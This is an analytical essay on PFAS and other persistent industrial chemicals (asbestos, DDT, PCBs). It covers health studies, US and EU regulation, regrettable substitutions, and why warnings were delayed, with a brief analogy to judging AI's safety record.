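Bilott's second case produced the best study of PFOA in people. Under the settlement, DuPont paid for the C8 Science Panel, three epidemiologists accepted by both sides. About 69,000 residents gave blood samples and medical histories in 2005 and 2006. Their median PFOA level was 28 parts per billion, compared with about 4 nationally. The panel used the plant's emissions and people's past addresses to estimate how much PFOA each person had absorbed over the years, then compared disease rates at different levels of exposure.

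The panel reported a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link for most of the more than fifty diseases it considered. The settlement defined "probable link" as more likely than not, a lower standard than scientists usually apply. In the main cancer study, of 32,254 adults, each 2.7-fold rise in estimated exposure was associated with a 34 percent higher risk of testicular cancer and a 10 percent higher risk of kidney cancer. The testicular cancer figure is based on only 17 cases, and the kidney cancer figure is compatible with no effect. People who had died before 2005 could not enroll, so the study may have missed some of the deadliest cancers. DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours later paid $670.7 million to settle about 3,500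 injury claims.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans in December 2023. It relied on tumors in animals and on biological changes typical of carcinogens in exposed people, and called the direct evidence of cancer in people "limited." It classed PFOS two categories lower, as possibly carcinogenic.

A weaker response to vaccines did more to tighten PFAS safety limits than any other health effect. In 2012 Philippe Grandjean and colleagues published a study of 587 children in the Faroe Islands, where seafood and pilot whale meat contain PFAS. Children with twice the PFAS levels at age five had about half the antibodies against tetanus and diphtheria at age seven. Whale meat also contains PCBs, which can weaken the immune system, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for them. Studies elsewhere have generally found smaller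 reductions. Lower antibody levels do not always mean more illness, and studies of how often children get infections have had conflicting results.

Regulators at first disagreed about how to use such results. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* recounts that New Jersey based its limit for PFOS on suppressed immunity in animals and cited the vaccine studies in support. In 2016 the EPA declined to base its advice on immune effects because of gaps in the data, and advised a maximum of 70 parts per trillion (ppt) for PFOA and PFOS together. In 2022 it did use the vaccine studies, and its interim advice for PFOA fell to 0.004 ppt, 17,500 times lower and below what laboratories can reliably measure.

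The largest study of deaths among people exposed to PFAS comes from northern Italy. In 2013 researchers surveying the country's rivers discovered that a factory in Trissino, in the Veneto region, had contaminated the water of some 150,000 people. In *All-cause, cardiovascular disease and cancer mortality* (2024), Biggeri and colleagues compared deaths in the 30 affected municipalities with those in the three surrounding provinces. They counted 51,621 deaths between 1985 and 2018, about 3,900 (8 percent) more than the 47,731 expected. Heart disease, kidney cancer and testicular cancer caused more deaths than expected.

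The excess is large in absolute terms but hard to interpret. The study had no data on individuals' diet, smoking or income, and differences in these could produce an 8 percent gap between neighboring areas. The study may also have understated a real effect, because it treated everyone in a municipality as exposed, including residents who had private wells or moved in late, and because the comparison provinces included the contaminated towns. Even if PFAS caused the whole excess, it would account for about one in 13 deaths in those towns.

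Nobody seriously disputes that PFOA and PFOS build up in people, or that in animals they damage the liver and harm offspring. In 2022 the US National Academies found sufficient evidence that PFAS exposure is associated with four outcomes in people: weaker antibody responses, high cholesterol, slower growth before and after birth, and kidney cancer. They rated the evidence for testicular cancer, thyroid disease and ulcerative colitis as limited.

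The association between PFAS and lower birth weight may partly have another explanation. Healthy kidneys filter more blood during pregnancy, and women whose kidneys do this less well may have both more PFAS in their blood and smaller babies. Studies that measure PFAS early in pregnancy, before this matters much, find a weaker link with birth weight. People with more PFOA in their blood also tend to have higher cholesterol, but when doctors gave cancer patients huge doses of PFOA as an experimental drug, their cholesterol fell. The evidence against PFOA is strong enough to justify keeping it out of drinking water, but estimates of how many people it has made ill are much less certain.

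### Blood levels after the phase-outs

3M stopped making PFOS in the United States by 2002. DuPont and seven other companies agreed in 2006 to eliminate PFOA by the end of 2015. The US government regularly tests the blood of a sample of the population, so the results are easy to follow:

| Chemical | Average in 1999–2000 (parts per billion) | Average in 2017–2018 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 30.4 | 4.3 | 86 percent |
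| PFOA | 5.2 | 1.4 | 73 percent |

This decline is a success, and it was much faster than the decline of PCBs. It happened mainly because companies, under pressure from the EPA, decided to stop years before the United States had any binding limit on PFAS in drinking water.

The body removes half of its PFOS and PFOA in roughly three years, but blood levels of PFOS took about six years to halve and those of PFOA about ten. People must therefore have kept taking in more, from contaminated water and food, old carpets and coatings, and other PFAS that turn into these two. Gaber and colleagues note that more than 90 percent of pregnant women in the United States still have contact with both.

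### From PFOA to GenX

Regrettable substitution means replacing a restricted substance with a similar one that turns out to be harmful too. DuPont still needed a fluorinated detergent to make Teflon, and in 2009 it introduced GenX. The main ingredient of GenX, HFPO-DA, has six carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in the chain. The body gets rid of GenX in days, an improvement on PFOA, but GenX is about as persistent in the environment.

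GenX soon reached drinking water. Researchers from the EPA and North Carolina State University found it in the Cape Fear River, downstream of a DuPont plant that Chemours had taken over. Samples taken in 2013 at a local water utility's intake averaged 631 ppt. Some of it was a by-product of another process at the plant, one that had released the compound since about 1980. Residents of Wilmington, which draws its water from the river, learned of it from their newspaper in June 2017.

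GenX damages the liver and kidneys of laboratory animals. In 2021 the EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, stricter than the 20 billionths it had set for PFOA five years earlier, so the replacement looked worse than the original. The EPA has since lowered the PFOA figure to 0.03 billionths, which makes GenX look much less potent than PFOA, though nobody has studied people with decades of exposure to GenX.

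Such substitutions are likely for two reasons. A replacement has to do the same job, so chemists look for a molecule with similar properties, and the useful properties of PFAS are hard to separate from the harmful ones. A new chemical also has less evidence against it because scientists have had less time to study it, so a company or regulator that compares the two records will tend to favor the less studied chemical. This is the clean-record argument applied to a single molecule, and it has been unreliable for PFAS.

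### From CFCs to trifluoroacetic acid

The treaty that saved the ozone layer led to another chain of replacements. As *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe* recounts, manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs and then with HFCs, each less harmful to ozone. Many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them back, and industry began moving to HFOs, which last only days in the air. Many of these gases break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a PFAS with two carbon atoms.

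The latest change of refrigerant made this worse. HFC-134a, long the standard gas in car air conditioners, turns only partly into TFA, while its replacement, HFO-1234yf, turns almost entirely into it, with a ton of the gas yielding about a ton of the acid. HFO-1234yf also breaks down quickly, so more of the acid falls near where people use the gas. Some pesticides and medicines are also sources of TFA.

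Natural processes remove TFA too slowly to stop it from accumulating. If its half-life were 500 years, about 97 percent of the TFA released over fifty years of steady emissions would remain at the end. *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* reports rising concentrations in rain, soil, drinking water, food plants and human blood, at levels far above those of other PFAS. The 2026 review *PFAS* cites tests of wine from several countries that found up to 620 micrograms of TFA per liter.

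Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) may be fairly harmless. *Changes in tropospheric air quality related to the protection of stratospheric ozone* points out that animals excrete it easily, it does not build up in food chains, and current exposures are far below toxic levels. The paper calls regulating all PFAS as one class "not scientifically defensible." But the evidence on people is thin. According to *The Effects of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA) in Humans*, nobody has studied in detail how the human body handles TFA, even though some anesthetics break down into it. In 2025 Germany proposed that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, partly because of eye defects in the offspring of exposed rabbits.

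It is too early to call this substitution regrettable. Replacing CFCs prevented enormous harm, and even a moderately toxic by-product would not make it a mistake. But if TFA does prove harmful, stopping emissions will only keep its level from rising further.

### Limits and settlements in the United States

The EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in American drinking water in April 2024. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, gives them as 4 ppt each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 ppt each for GenX, PFHxS and PFNA. Another rule covers mixtures of four chemicals, including the four-carbon PFBS. Utilities divide the concentration of each, in ppt, by a level considered safe and add up the results:

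hazard index = GenX/10 + PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + PFBS/2,000

The index may not exceed 1. Water with 9 ppt of GenX and 9 ppt of PFHxS would meet both individual limits but fail the mixture rule, with an index of 1.8.

On May 18, 2026, the EPA proposed to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let utilities ask for two more years, until 2031, to meet them. According to the EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), many utilities need the time to test their water, raise money and build treatment plants. The agency also proposed to repeal all the other PFAS limits, arguing that it had not followed the required public comment procedure when it set them. This would leave a federal limit on PFOA but none on its replacement, GenX.

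The repeal has not happened yet. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that the agency had already asked a federal appeals court to strike down the disputed limits, but the judges refused in January 2026 to do so without a full hearing. They heard the case on September 18. Jones found that, as of November 21, neither proposal was final, so the 2024 rule still stood.

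PFOA and PFOS also remain hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which lets the government make polluters pay for cleanup. In August 2026 judges rejected the waste industry's challenge to that designation (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*). The following month the EPA withdrew guidelines meant to keep PFAS out of drinking water. *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water* (Weston, 2026) calls this a heavy blow to North Carolina, where about one person in three drinks contaminated water.

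Lawsuits have cost the companies far more than regulators' fines. In June 2023 DuPont, Chemours and Corteva, another company descended from DuPont, agreed to pay American water utilities $1.18 billion, and 3M, without admitting liability, agreed to pay them at least $10.3 billion. In 2025 the DuPont companies settled with New Jersey for up to $2 billion. These sums are small next to the damage. A study for the European Commission put the cost of PFAS pollution in Europe at €440 billion or more by mid-century (Weizman, 2026, *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050*).

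### Europe's attempt to restrict the whole class

The EU first restricted PFAS a few at a time. The European Court of Auditors found in Special Report 31/2026 that each restriction takes five years on average, and that companies often replace a banned PFAS with another already on the market. At that pace, restricting 1,400 chemicals one after another would take 7,000 years. Regulators also handle related chemicals together. The EU has just added a family of PFAS with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent organic pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026). But new PFAS can still reach the market faster than regulators can assess them this way.

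The auditors also found that the EU's principle of "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because the law did not produce enough information to assess most of them. Between 2020 and 2025, a third of member states carried out no targeted checks on whether companies obeyed the restrictions.

In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting the whole class instead, with exceptions where necessary. The proposal covers around 14,000 substances, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Companies could no longer avoid restrictions by switching to a closely related chemical. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) supported EU-wide action in March 2026, finding existing rules insufficient. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion, also in favor of a restriction, on November 19, the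 day after the auditors published their report. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the formal evaluation at almost five and a half years.

The restriction is not yet law. The next step is a proposal from the European Commission, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027. The auditors note that no other new PFAS restriction has started at EU level since the broad proposal, which may therefore have delayed narrower measures. Some rules already in preparation have since come in, including limits on PFAS in food packaging that took effect in August 2026.

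### The case for essential uses

Manufacturers argue that a broad ban would remove products that people cannot yet replace. Chipmakers use PFAS to etch and clean circuits, surgeons implant artificial blood vessels made of a form of Teflon, and aircraft makers use PFAS in seals that have to withstand heat, fuel and pressure together. Firefighting foam with PFAS puts out burning fuel quickly, which has saved lives on ships and at airports. Nonstick pans and stain-resistant carpets are much easier to do without.

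The usual way to separate these cases comes from the Montreal Protocol, which allowed continued use of CFCs where it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and no acceptable alternative existed. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits similarly supported targeted exemptions. The risk committee wanted any exemption to come with plans for controlling emissions, labels for consumers and reports to ECHA. Environmental groups accept some exemptions but want them "few and strictly time-limited," in the words of EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). The committees considered eight sectors, including military equipment and some medical applications, only in general terms (ECHA, 2026).

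Manufacturers also argue that regulators should treat fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes Teflon, separately from PFOA and its relatives, because fluoropolymer molecules are too large to enter cells. That is reasonable for a finished pan or an implant. But the people around Washington Works drank PFOA because DuPont used it to make Teflon and released it into the air and the river, and the river in North Carolina contains GenX for much the same reason. The case for exempting a harmless product therefore also has to account for what the factory emits and what happens to the product as waste.

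## Unknown harms and ignored warnings

Most of these substances did several kinds of harm, which people learned about at different times. In 1950 a British factory inspector could read in official reports that asbestos scars the lungs, but hardly anyone connected it with mesothelioma. A common defense of the companies and governments involved, that these substances spread before anyone understood the harm, is therefore only partly true.

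### Who knew, and when

Knowledge of a particular harm can be in one of four states:

1. Nobody suspects the harm.
2. Somebody suspects it, but nobody has tested the suspicion properly.
3. The maker has good evidence and the public does not.
4. The evidence is public, and governments tolerate the harm.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes "societal ignorance", when nobody has the relevant information, from "institutional ignorance", when somebody has it but the decision-makers don't. More research can help with the first, but when a company already has the information, the public needs the company to disclose it.

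Miners began digging chrysotile asbestos at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, but no one is recorded as suspecting that it scarred lungs until the 1890s. From 1898 to 1930, people suspected the harm but did not test for it properly. Experiments on rats in 1911 gave what a medical inspector later called "reasonable grounds for suspicion", but Gee and Greenberg recount that official British inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. The evidence was public from 1930, but governments tolerated the harm for decades.

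The cancers caused by asbestos also went from unknown harm to ignored warning, but later. The European Environment Agency classes mesothelioma as a surprise until 1959, although a few doctors had already seen cases in people exposed to asbestos. Britain's 1969 limit on factory dust was set without taking cancer into account, even though the evidence was public by then. Peto later estimated that one in ten workers would develop asbestosis at that limit, so it did not control even the disease that inspectors had known about since 1930.

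The defense that the harms were unknown works best for DDT. *DDT*, by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues, reports that officials barred the chemical from the inside of dairies in 1948, but that few people then worried about wildlife. Through the 1950s people suspected that spraying killed birds. *Silent Spring* made the evidence public in 1962, and governments tolerated the harm for about another decade. Eggshells had been thinning for twenty years before anyone suspected it.

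Suspicion of PCBs came before their mass production. By 1899 doctors had identified chloracne, a painful skin disease, among workers in the chlorinated chemicals industry. From 1937 the makers also had evidence of liver damage. Drinker published this evidence and presented it at a meeting that public health officials attended, but Koppe and Keys, who wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter on PCBs, conclude that it stayed largely within the industry. The president of Halowax ended the meeting by stressing the need to avoid "mob hysteria" among the workers. Nobody seems to have suspected that PCBs were in wildlife until Jensen found his unexplained peaks.

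From 1961 to around 2000, the maker of PFOA and PFOS had evidence of harm that the public did not have. The evidence has been public since then, but governments still tolerate some exposure. Most of the thousands of other PFAS are suspected of being harmful but have not been tested.

The claim that the substances spread before anyone understood the harm is therefore true for mesothelioma, thin eggshells and the contamination of wildlife with PCBs. It is false for asbestosis, because world use of asbestos peaked half a century after the 1930 survey. For PFAS, it is true only of people outside the companies.

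### How long the delays were

The table uses a loose definition of "credible warning" that includes any specific alarm from an informed person or official. "Acceptance" means that most specialists agreed the substance did serious harm, and a "major restriction" is a legal ban on a wide range of uses in at least one country. The numbers in parentheses show the number of years since the date in the previous column.

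| Substance | Mass use begins | First credible warning | Broad scientific acceptance | First major restriction | Warning to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 (19) | 1930 (32) | 1982 (52) | 84 years |
| DDT | 1945 | 1948 (3) | 1968 (20) | about 1970 (2) | 22 years |
| PCBs | 1929 | 1937 (8) | 1969 (32) | 1972 (3) | 35 years |
| PFAS | about 1950 | 1961 (11) | about 2011 (50) | 2008 (−3) | 47 years |

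Several of these dates are debatable. The acceptance date for asbestos refers to asbestosis, and the one for PFAS refers to human disease caused by PFOA. The PFAS restriction is the European Union's ban on most uses of PFOS, which took effect before scientists had settled whether PFAS cause human disease. The other three restrictions are Swedish. Sweden acted early, so people elsewhere usually waited longer. Britain, for example, banned asbestos 17 years after Sweden did.

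The delays before restriction are much shorter under a stricter definition, which counts a warning only if it rests on published evidence that outsiders can check and concerns either serious harm or worldwide contamination. The warnings then date from 1930 for asbestos (52 years before restriction), 1967 for DDT (3 years), 1966 for PCBs (6 years) and 2001 for PFAS (7 years).

Both definitions are biased. The loose one is biased by hindsight, because historians remember the factory inspector who was right about asbestos and forget the warnings that proved wrong. The strict one starts counting after much of the delay is over, and a company can shorten its measured delay by withholding its evidence. Still, the comparison shows that most of the delay came before good evidence became public for DDT, PCBs and PFAS, but afterward for asbestos.

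The asbestos figure also depends on what counts as a restriction. If Britain's weak 1931 dust rules count, the delay is 33 years instead of 84 under the loose definition, and one year under the strict one. For mesothelioma alone, the Swedish ban came 22 years after the South African study.

### Why warnings did not lead to action

The fullest attempt to explain such delays is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume contains 14 case studies, including asbestos and PCBs. For each, the editors asked specialists when the first credible warning came, how the authorities responded, what costs and benefits followed, and what others could learn. The second volume added cases on DDT, leaded fuel and mercury, among others.

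The project is best known for its twelve lessons, which include long-term monitoring of health and the environment, attention to what workers and other laypeople notice, regulators independent of the industries they oversee, and action once there are "reasonable grounds for concern". The European Environment Agency judges in the preface to the first volume that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Because the editors picked mostly well-known hazards, the project is better evidence of how delays arise than of how often they occur.

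The law and scientific custom contribute to delay by putting the burden of proof on whoever alleges harm. Suppose a factory's workforce would normally have 10 cases of some disease, and exposure to a chemical raises the expected number to 15. Researchers usually report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least that high less than 5 percent of the time, which here requires at least 16 cases. About 57 percent of the time, the study will find 15 or fewer and miss a chemical that raises the risk by half. If the company describes that result as evidence of safety, it holds claims of safety to a much lower standard than claims of harm. The European Environment Agency found this double standard among promoters of technologies.

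The law can place the burden of proof on manufacturers. The European Environment Agency cites a 1973 Swedish law that let regulators act on scientific suspicion of risk alone and required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring new tests. The EPA could order a company to test one only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment, which was often hard to show without test results. Over the next 25 years, the agency required tests on fewer than 200 of these chemicals. PFOA and PFOS were among the existing chemicals, so DuPont and 3M could keep selling them. Congress did address PCBs in a separate section of the act, but their dangers were already widely known by then.

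Academic research did little to fill the gap, because it tends to focus on hazards that are already well known. In *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, Philippe Grandjean, who led the Faroe Islands vaccine study, counted articles in 78 environmental and toxicological journals from 2000 to 2009. He found 8,926 articles on lead and only 271 on PFOS, even though this was the decade after scientists found PFOS in wildlife around the world. In 2006 the EPA named 13 widely produced chemicals that urgently needed study. Together they appeared 352 times, and five never appeared at all. Extending the search through 2011 gave much the same result.

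Grandjean attributes the imbalance mainly to practical obstacles and incentives rather than bad faith. Laboratories already own instruments that measure lead and PCBs, while a new chemical may require expensive equipment and years of work on methods. Universities reward frequent publication, and funders prefer projects with predictable outcomes. Grandjean admits that he contributed to the problem by publishing many papers on lead and mercury. A ratio of 33 to 1 is hard to justify when lead's toxicity was already so well established, although article counts are a crude measure and research on lead has taught scientists things that apply to other poisons.

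Delay can also be profitable. The costs of restricting a substance fall immediately on identifiable companies and workers, while the people who benefit never know that they would have fallen ill. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, the year after most experts had accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. The company was paying some widows of workers with asbestosis £1 a week, under arrangements that had barely changed since the 1930s. Gee and Greenberg argue that the low price of asbestos, which excluded most of the cost of disease and cleanup, also slowed the spread of substitutes.

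### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a more sympathetic account of delay in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Controlling a technology takes both knowledge of its bad effects and the power to change it, and he argued that people rarely have both at once. A technology is easy to change early in its life, but people can't yet predict its social consequences. By the time they discover the unwanted ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy and society that changing it is "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

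A technology gets harder to control partly because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" want it to continue. It can also be physically hard to remove, even if nobody defends it.

The dilemma explains some of the delays well. DDT could not have been restricted in 1946 for its effect on eggshells, because nobody had measured that effect yet. By the time Jensen identified PCBs in wildlife, they were already in transformers all over the industrial world. The first restrictions covered open uses such as paint, because replacing the sealed equipment would have cost far more. Asbestos in existing buildings is a similar problem.

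Other delays were refusals to act. Britain hardly tried to enforce its 1931 asbestos rules, although doing so required no new technology. Substitutes were also available, and many American oil refineries were using mineral wool as insulation by the 1940s and 1950s. In 1969 Monsanto publicly questioned whether the residues in marine life were PCBs, while acknowledging in an internal plan that contamination had spread across the United States and parts of Europe. Koppe and Keys report that the company rejected stopping production in that plan because it would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar".

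PFAS fit Collingridge's dilemma least well. DuPont had evidence that PFOA was toxic within about a decade of starting to use it, and it controlled its own factory. The company therefore had both the knowledge and the power to act early on, which Collingridge treats as a rare and fortunate case, but it kept using PFOA for another half century.

Even when nobody can foresee a harm, people can often foresee that it would be hard to undo. Chemists knew from the start that PCBs resist breakdown. The European Environment Agency argues that this should have been a warning, because any problem that emerged would take many years to go away. Collingridge similarly advised choosing technologies that people can correct easily if they turn out to be wrong, and DDT was easier to correct than PCBs.

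These histories give some support to the claim that people fix technological harms in time. For DDT, PCBs and PFAS, at least one government acted within ten years of outsiders getting good evidence of harm, which is quicker than the usual accounts suggest. But a government can respond quickly to the evidence and still be too late to prevent much of the damage. Sweden restricted PCBs six years after Jensen's announcement, but this was 43 years after mass production began, and much of what had escaped by then could not be recovered. Even if asbestos had been banned worldwide in 1960, people would have kept dying for decades from earlier exposure.

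### Reforms since 2007

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, moved much of the testing from governments to companies. Anyone who makes or imports at least one ton of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. Unlike the American law of 1976, REACH also applied this requirement to most chemicals already on the market, with a final registration deadline in 2018. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances. The required tests become more demanding as the tonnage rises, so a chemical sold in small amounts can still have little safety data.

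REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, made companies pay for safety evidence, but authorities must usually still show that a registered chemical poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. This can take a long time, as the slow progress on PFAS shows.

REACH also requires companies to assess many chemicals for persistence and buildup in living things, which would probably have flagged DDT and PCBs early. PFOA would have been easier to miss because the standard test measures how much of a chemical fish absorb from water, and fish absorb little PFOA. Regulators had to rely on evidence from people and other mammals instead. In 2023 the EU added hazard classes for chemicals that are persistent and mobile in water, so the rules now cover a danger that regulators' experience with DDT had not prepared them for.

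In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, which fixes the worst flaw in the old law. It must also evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule and reach a decision on each new chemical before companies may sell it. But by the end of 2024, the agency had fully evaluated and issued final restrictions on only five existing chemicals, one of them asbestos.

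In June 2025 governments meeting in Uruguay set up a UN science panel, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. Its tasks include assessing the evidence on known hazards and looking for new ones, which could draw research toward the chemicals that Grandjean found neglected. The panel is too new to judge by results. It cannot restrict a chemical or make a company open its files, so a panel like it could not have forced DuPont to disclose what it knew about C8 in 1984.

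## A pattern, or four bad cases picked in hindsight

People remember asbestos, DDT, PCBs and PFAS because they turned out badly. Chemicals that were used for decades without hurting anyone rarely have their histories written. A defender of the clean-record argument can therefore fairly object that these four cases show how industrial chemicals can cause harm but not how often they do, just as studying only crashed airplanes wouldn't reveal how often airplanes crash.

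A single counterexample refutes the claim that people always notice technological harm and fix it in time, even if the example was picked in hindsight. But a forecaster needs a base rate, which can't be calculated from four bad cases without knowing the total number of cases they were picked from.

### Three ways to count

The largest available denominator is the number of registered chemicals worldwide. Lai's *Cheminformatics and Computational Approaches for Identifying and Managing Unknown Chemicals* puts it at more than 350,000, a figure Zhanyun Wang and colleagues reached in 2020 by combining national and regional inventories. Four out of 350,000 is about one in 90,000, which would be very reassuring.

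That fraction counts a family of chemicals once in the numerator but counts each member separately in the denominator. PCBs are 209 compounds, and there are about 10,000 known PFAS. Counting every member in the numerator too raises the rate about 2,500-fold, to about 3 percent, although nobody has shown that most PFAS are harmful. The calculation also counts every untested chemical as safe.

Most registered chemicals could never have done worldwide damage, because companies make very little of them or because they break down quickly. It is fairer to compare the four with other lasting materials that people use everywhere. In a list of ten such materials, five did serious, widespread harm (asbestos, CFCs, DDT, PCBs and PFAS) and five did not (aluminum, glass, glass wool, porcelain and stainless steel). Common plastics could go in either group. Hindsight can affect this list as easily as it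 affected the original four. Adding five more harmless materials lowers the share that did harm from half to a third, while dropping the metals and minerals raises it to 100 percent.

Counted as a single general-purpose technology, industrial chemistry has done slow harm on a global scale, so the rate is one in one. That is about 90,000 times the rate in the first count, though the facts are the same.

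"AI" can refer to something at any of these levels. One trained model is like one chemical, since developers have made enormous numbers of models and most have hurt nobody. A model that hundreds of millions of people use is more like a material made in bulk. The whole field is like industrial chemistry, and this is usually what people mean when they compare AI to electricity and the car. Someone who counts whole technologies to show that the record is clean should count chemistry as a whole too, not molecule by molecule. Chemistry is then one bad entry on a short list, alongside the internal combustion engine, which brought leaded fuel. One entry is too few for a reliable rate, and whether the harm was catastrophic is a separate question.

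### Testing every chemical the same way

Researchers can avoid much of the hindsight by judging a chemical only by its properties rather than its history, using thresholds from the Stockholm Convention. A chemical counts as persistent if its half-life is over two months in water or six months in soil or sediment. It counts as accumulating in living things if its concentration in fish can exceed 5,000 times that in the water. A half-life of more than two days in air suggests it can travel far. The convention also requires evidence of toxicity.

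In 2012 Martin Scheringer and colleagues applied such thresholds to 93,144 organic chemicals in *How Many Persistent Organic Pollutants Should We Expect?* Laboratory measurements exist for only a small share of these chemicals, so the team used computer models to estimate each one's properties from its molecular structure. They used the European Union's threshold for toxicity. *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention* (Blepp, Groß and colleagues, 2012) reports that 574 chemicals, about one in 160, were over all four thresholds, and that 510 of them were not yet under the treaty. With stricter thresholds, 193 remained.

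The 574 included most of the pollutants governments had already listed. This is some evidence that the thresholds work, but it is weaker than it seems, because experts set them with chemicals like DDT and PCBs in mind.

Other teams got very different numbers. *Screening for PBT chemicals among the existing and new chemicals* (2012), by Strempel and colleagues, flagged about five times as many chemicals as Scheringer's team did. Blepp and colleagues summarize several other screenings, including those by Lerche, by Rorije, and by Öberg and Iqbal:

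| Team | Chemicals screened | Properties required | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerche (2002) | 200,000 | Persistence, buildup, toxicity, travel | 12 | 0.006% |
| Rorije (2011) | 64,721 | Persistence, buildup | 1,986 | 3.1% |
| Öberg and Iqbal (2012) | 48,782 | Persistence, buildup, travel | 68 | 0.14% |
| Scheringer (2012) | 93,144 | Persistence, buildup, toxicity, travel | 574 | 0.6% |
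| Strempel (2012) | 95,000 | Persistence, buildup, toxicity | 2,889 | 3.0% |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of properties and thresholds. Strempel's team used the EU's thresholds, which are easier to exceed than the treaty's, and did not consider whether a chemical travels. But Lerche and Scheringer both required the same four properties, and the shares they found still differ about a hundredfold. Strempel's team found that uncertain data on persistence was the largest source of uncertainty in their total.

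Strempel's team also screened 2,781 chemicals from the EU's list of those introduced since 1981 and flagged 5 percent, compared with 3 percent of the whole set. These chemicals came to market after rich countries had restricted DDT and PCBs, so there is little sign that chemists had learned to avoid such molecules. European and North American lists also omit some chemicals. *Screening new persistent and bioaccumulative organics in China's inventory of industrial chemicals* examined 14,938 substances and found that those registered only in China were generally more persistent, built up more in living things and traveled more easily than the rest.

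The treaty covers far fewer chemicals than even the strict version of Scheringer's list. It covered 12 chemicals or groups at first and 22 in 2012. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* counts 39 by January 2024, though totals vary with how one counts groups, and governments added three more in 2025. One reason for the gap is that most of the flagged chemicals are obscure, and only 15 of the 574 were made in bulk.

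Those 15 are the most informative group, because they had both the worrying properties and the production volume to do damage. By the end of 2012, governments had listed or were reviewing five of them: DDT, hexachlorobenzene, an ingredient of PFOS and two flame retardants. The Stockholm Convention's current list also includes dicofol, a pesticide made from DDT. It also covers PFOA and compounds that turn into it, at least one of which was among the 15. So governments have acted on, or are bound to act on, at least seven of the 15, or nearly half. Since governments consider the same properties when they list a chemical, this result partly reflects their agreement with the models and is only partly a test of whether the chemicals did harm.

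The thresholds also produce both false negatives and false positives. The one for buildup suits chemicals that dissolve in fat, so it can miss PFOA and TFA. A silicone fluid called D4 can exceed the separate thresholds even though it may do little harm in remote places. Of the 574 chemicals, 98 percent contain chlorine, bromine or fluorine, but governments have since listed UV-328, a plastic additive that contains none of these. Seabirds on remote islands take in a lot of UV-328 by swallowing plastic debris, a route that a model of the molecule alone would leave out.

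Frank Wania and Michael McLachlan, two environmental chemists, argued in 2024 that so many chemicals can now pass the treaty's screening stage that countries may be unable to carry out all the resulting listings. In *Correspondence on “The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads”*, Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues (2025) replied that screening is meant to decide which chemicals get a fuller assessment and doesn't need to reject many. They wrote that if there is too much work, governments should strengthen implementation. On either view, passing the screen is not enough to make the case against a chemical.

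Newer software may not settle how many such chemicals there are. *Application of Deep Learning to Predict the Persistence, Bioaccumulation, and Toxicity* trained a model on 3,102 supposedly harmful chemicals, but experts had verified only 317 of them. The other 2,785 came from Strempel's list of *potentially* harmful chemicals. If the model's results match those of Strempel's team, that may simply be because it reproduces the team's errors.

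### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Anyone who collects ignored warnings should also collect the warnings that proved wrong. For the first *Late lessons* volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and gathered 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm.

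Their definition has two parts, as the European Environment Agency sets it out. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner sorted the cases like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion, passive smoking and lung cancer |
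| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would add another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
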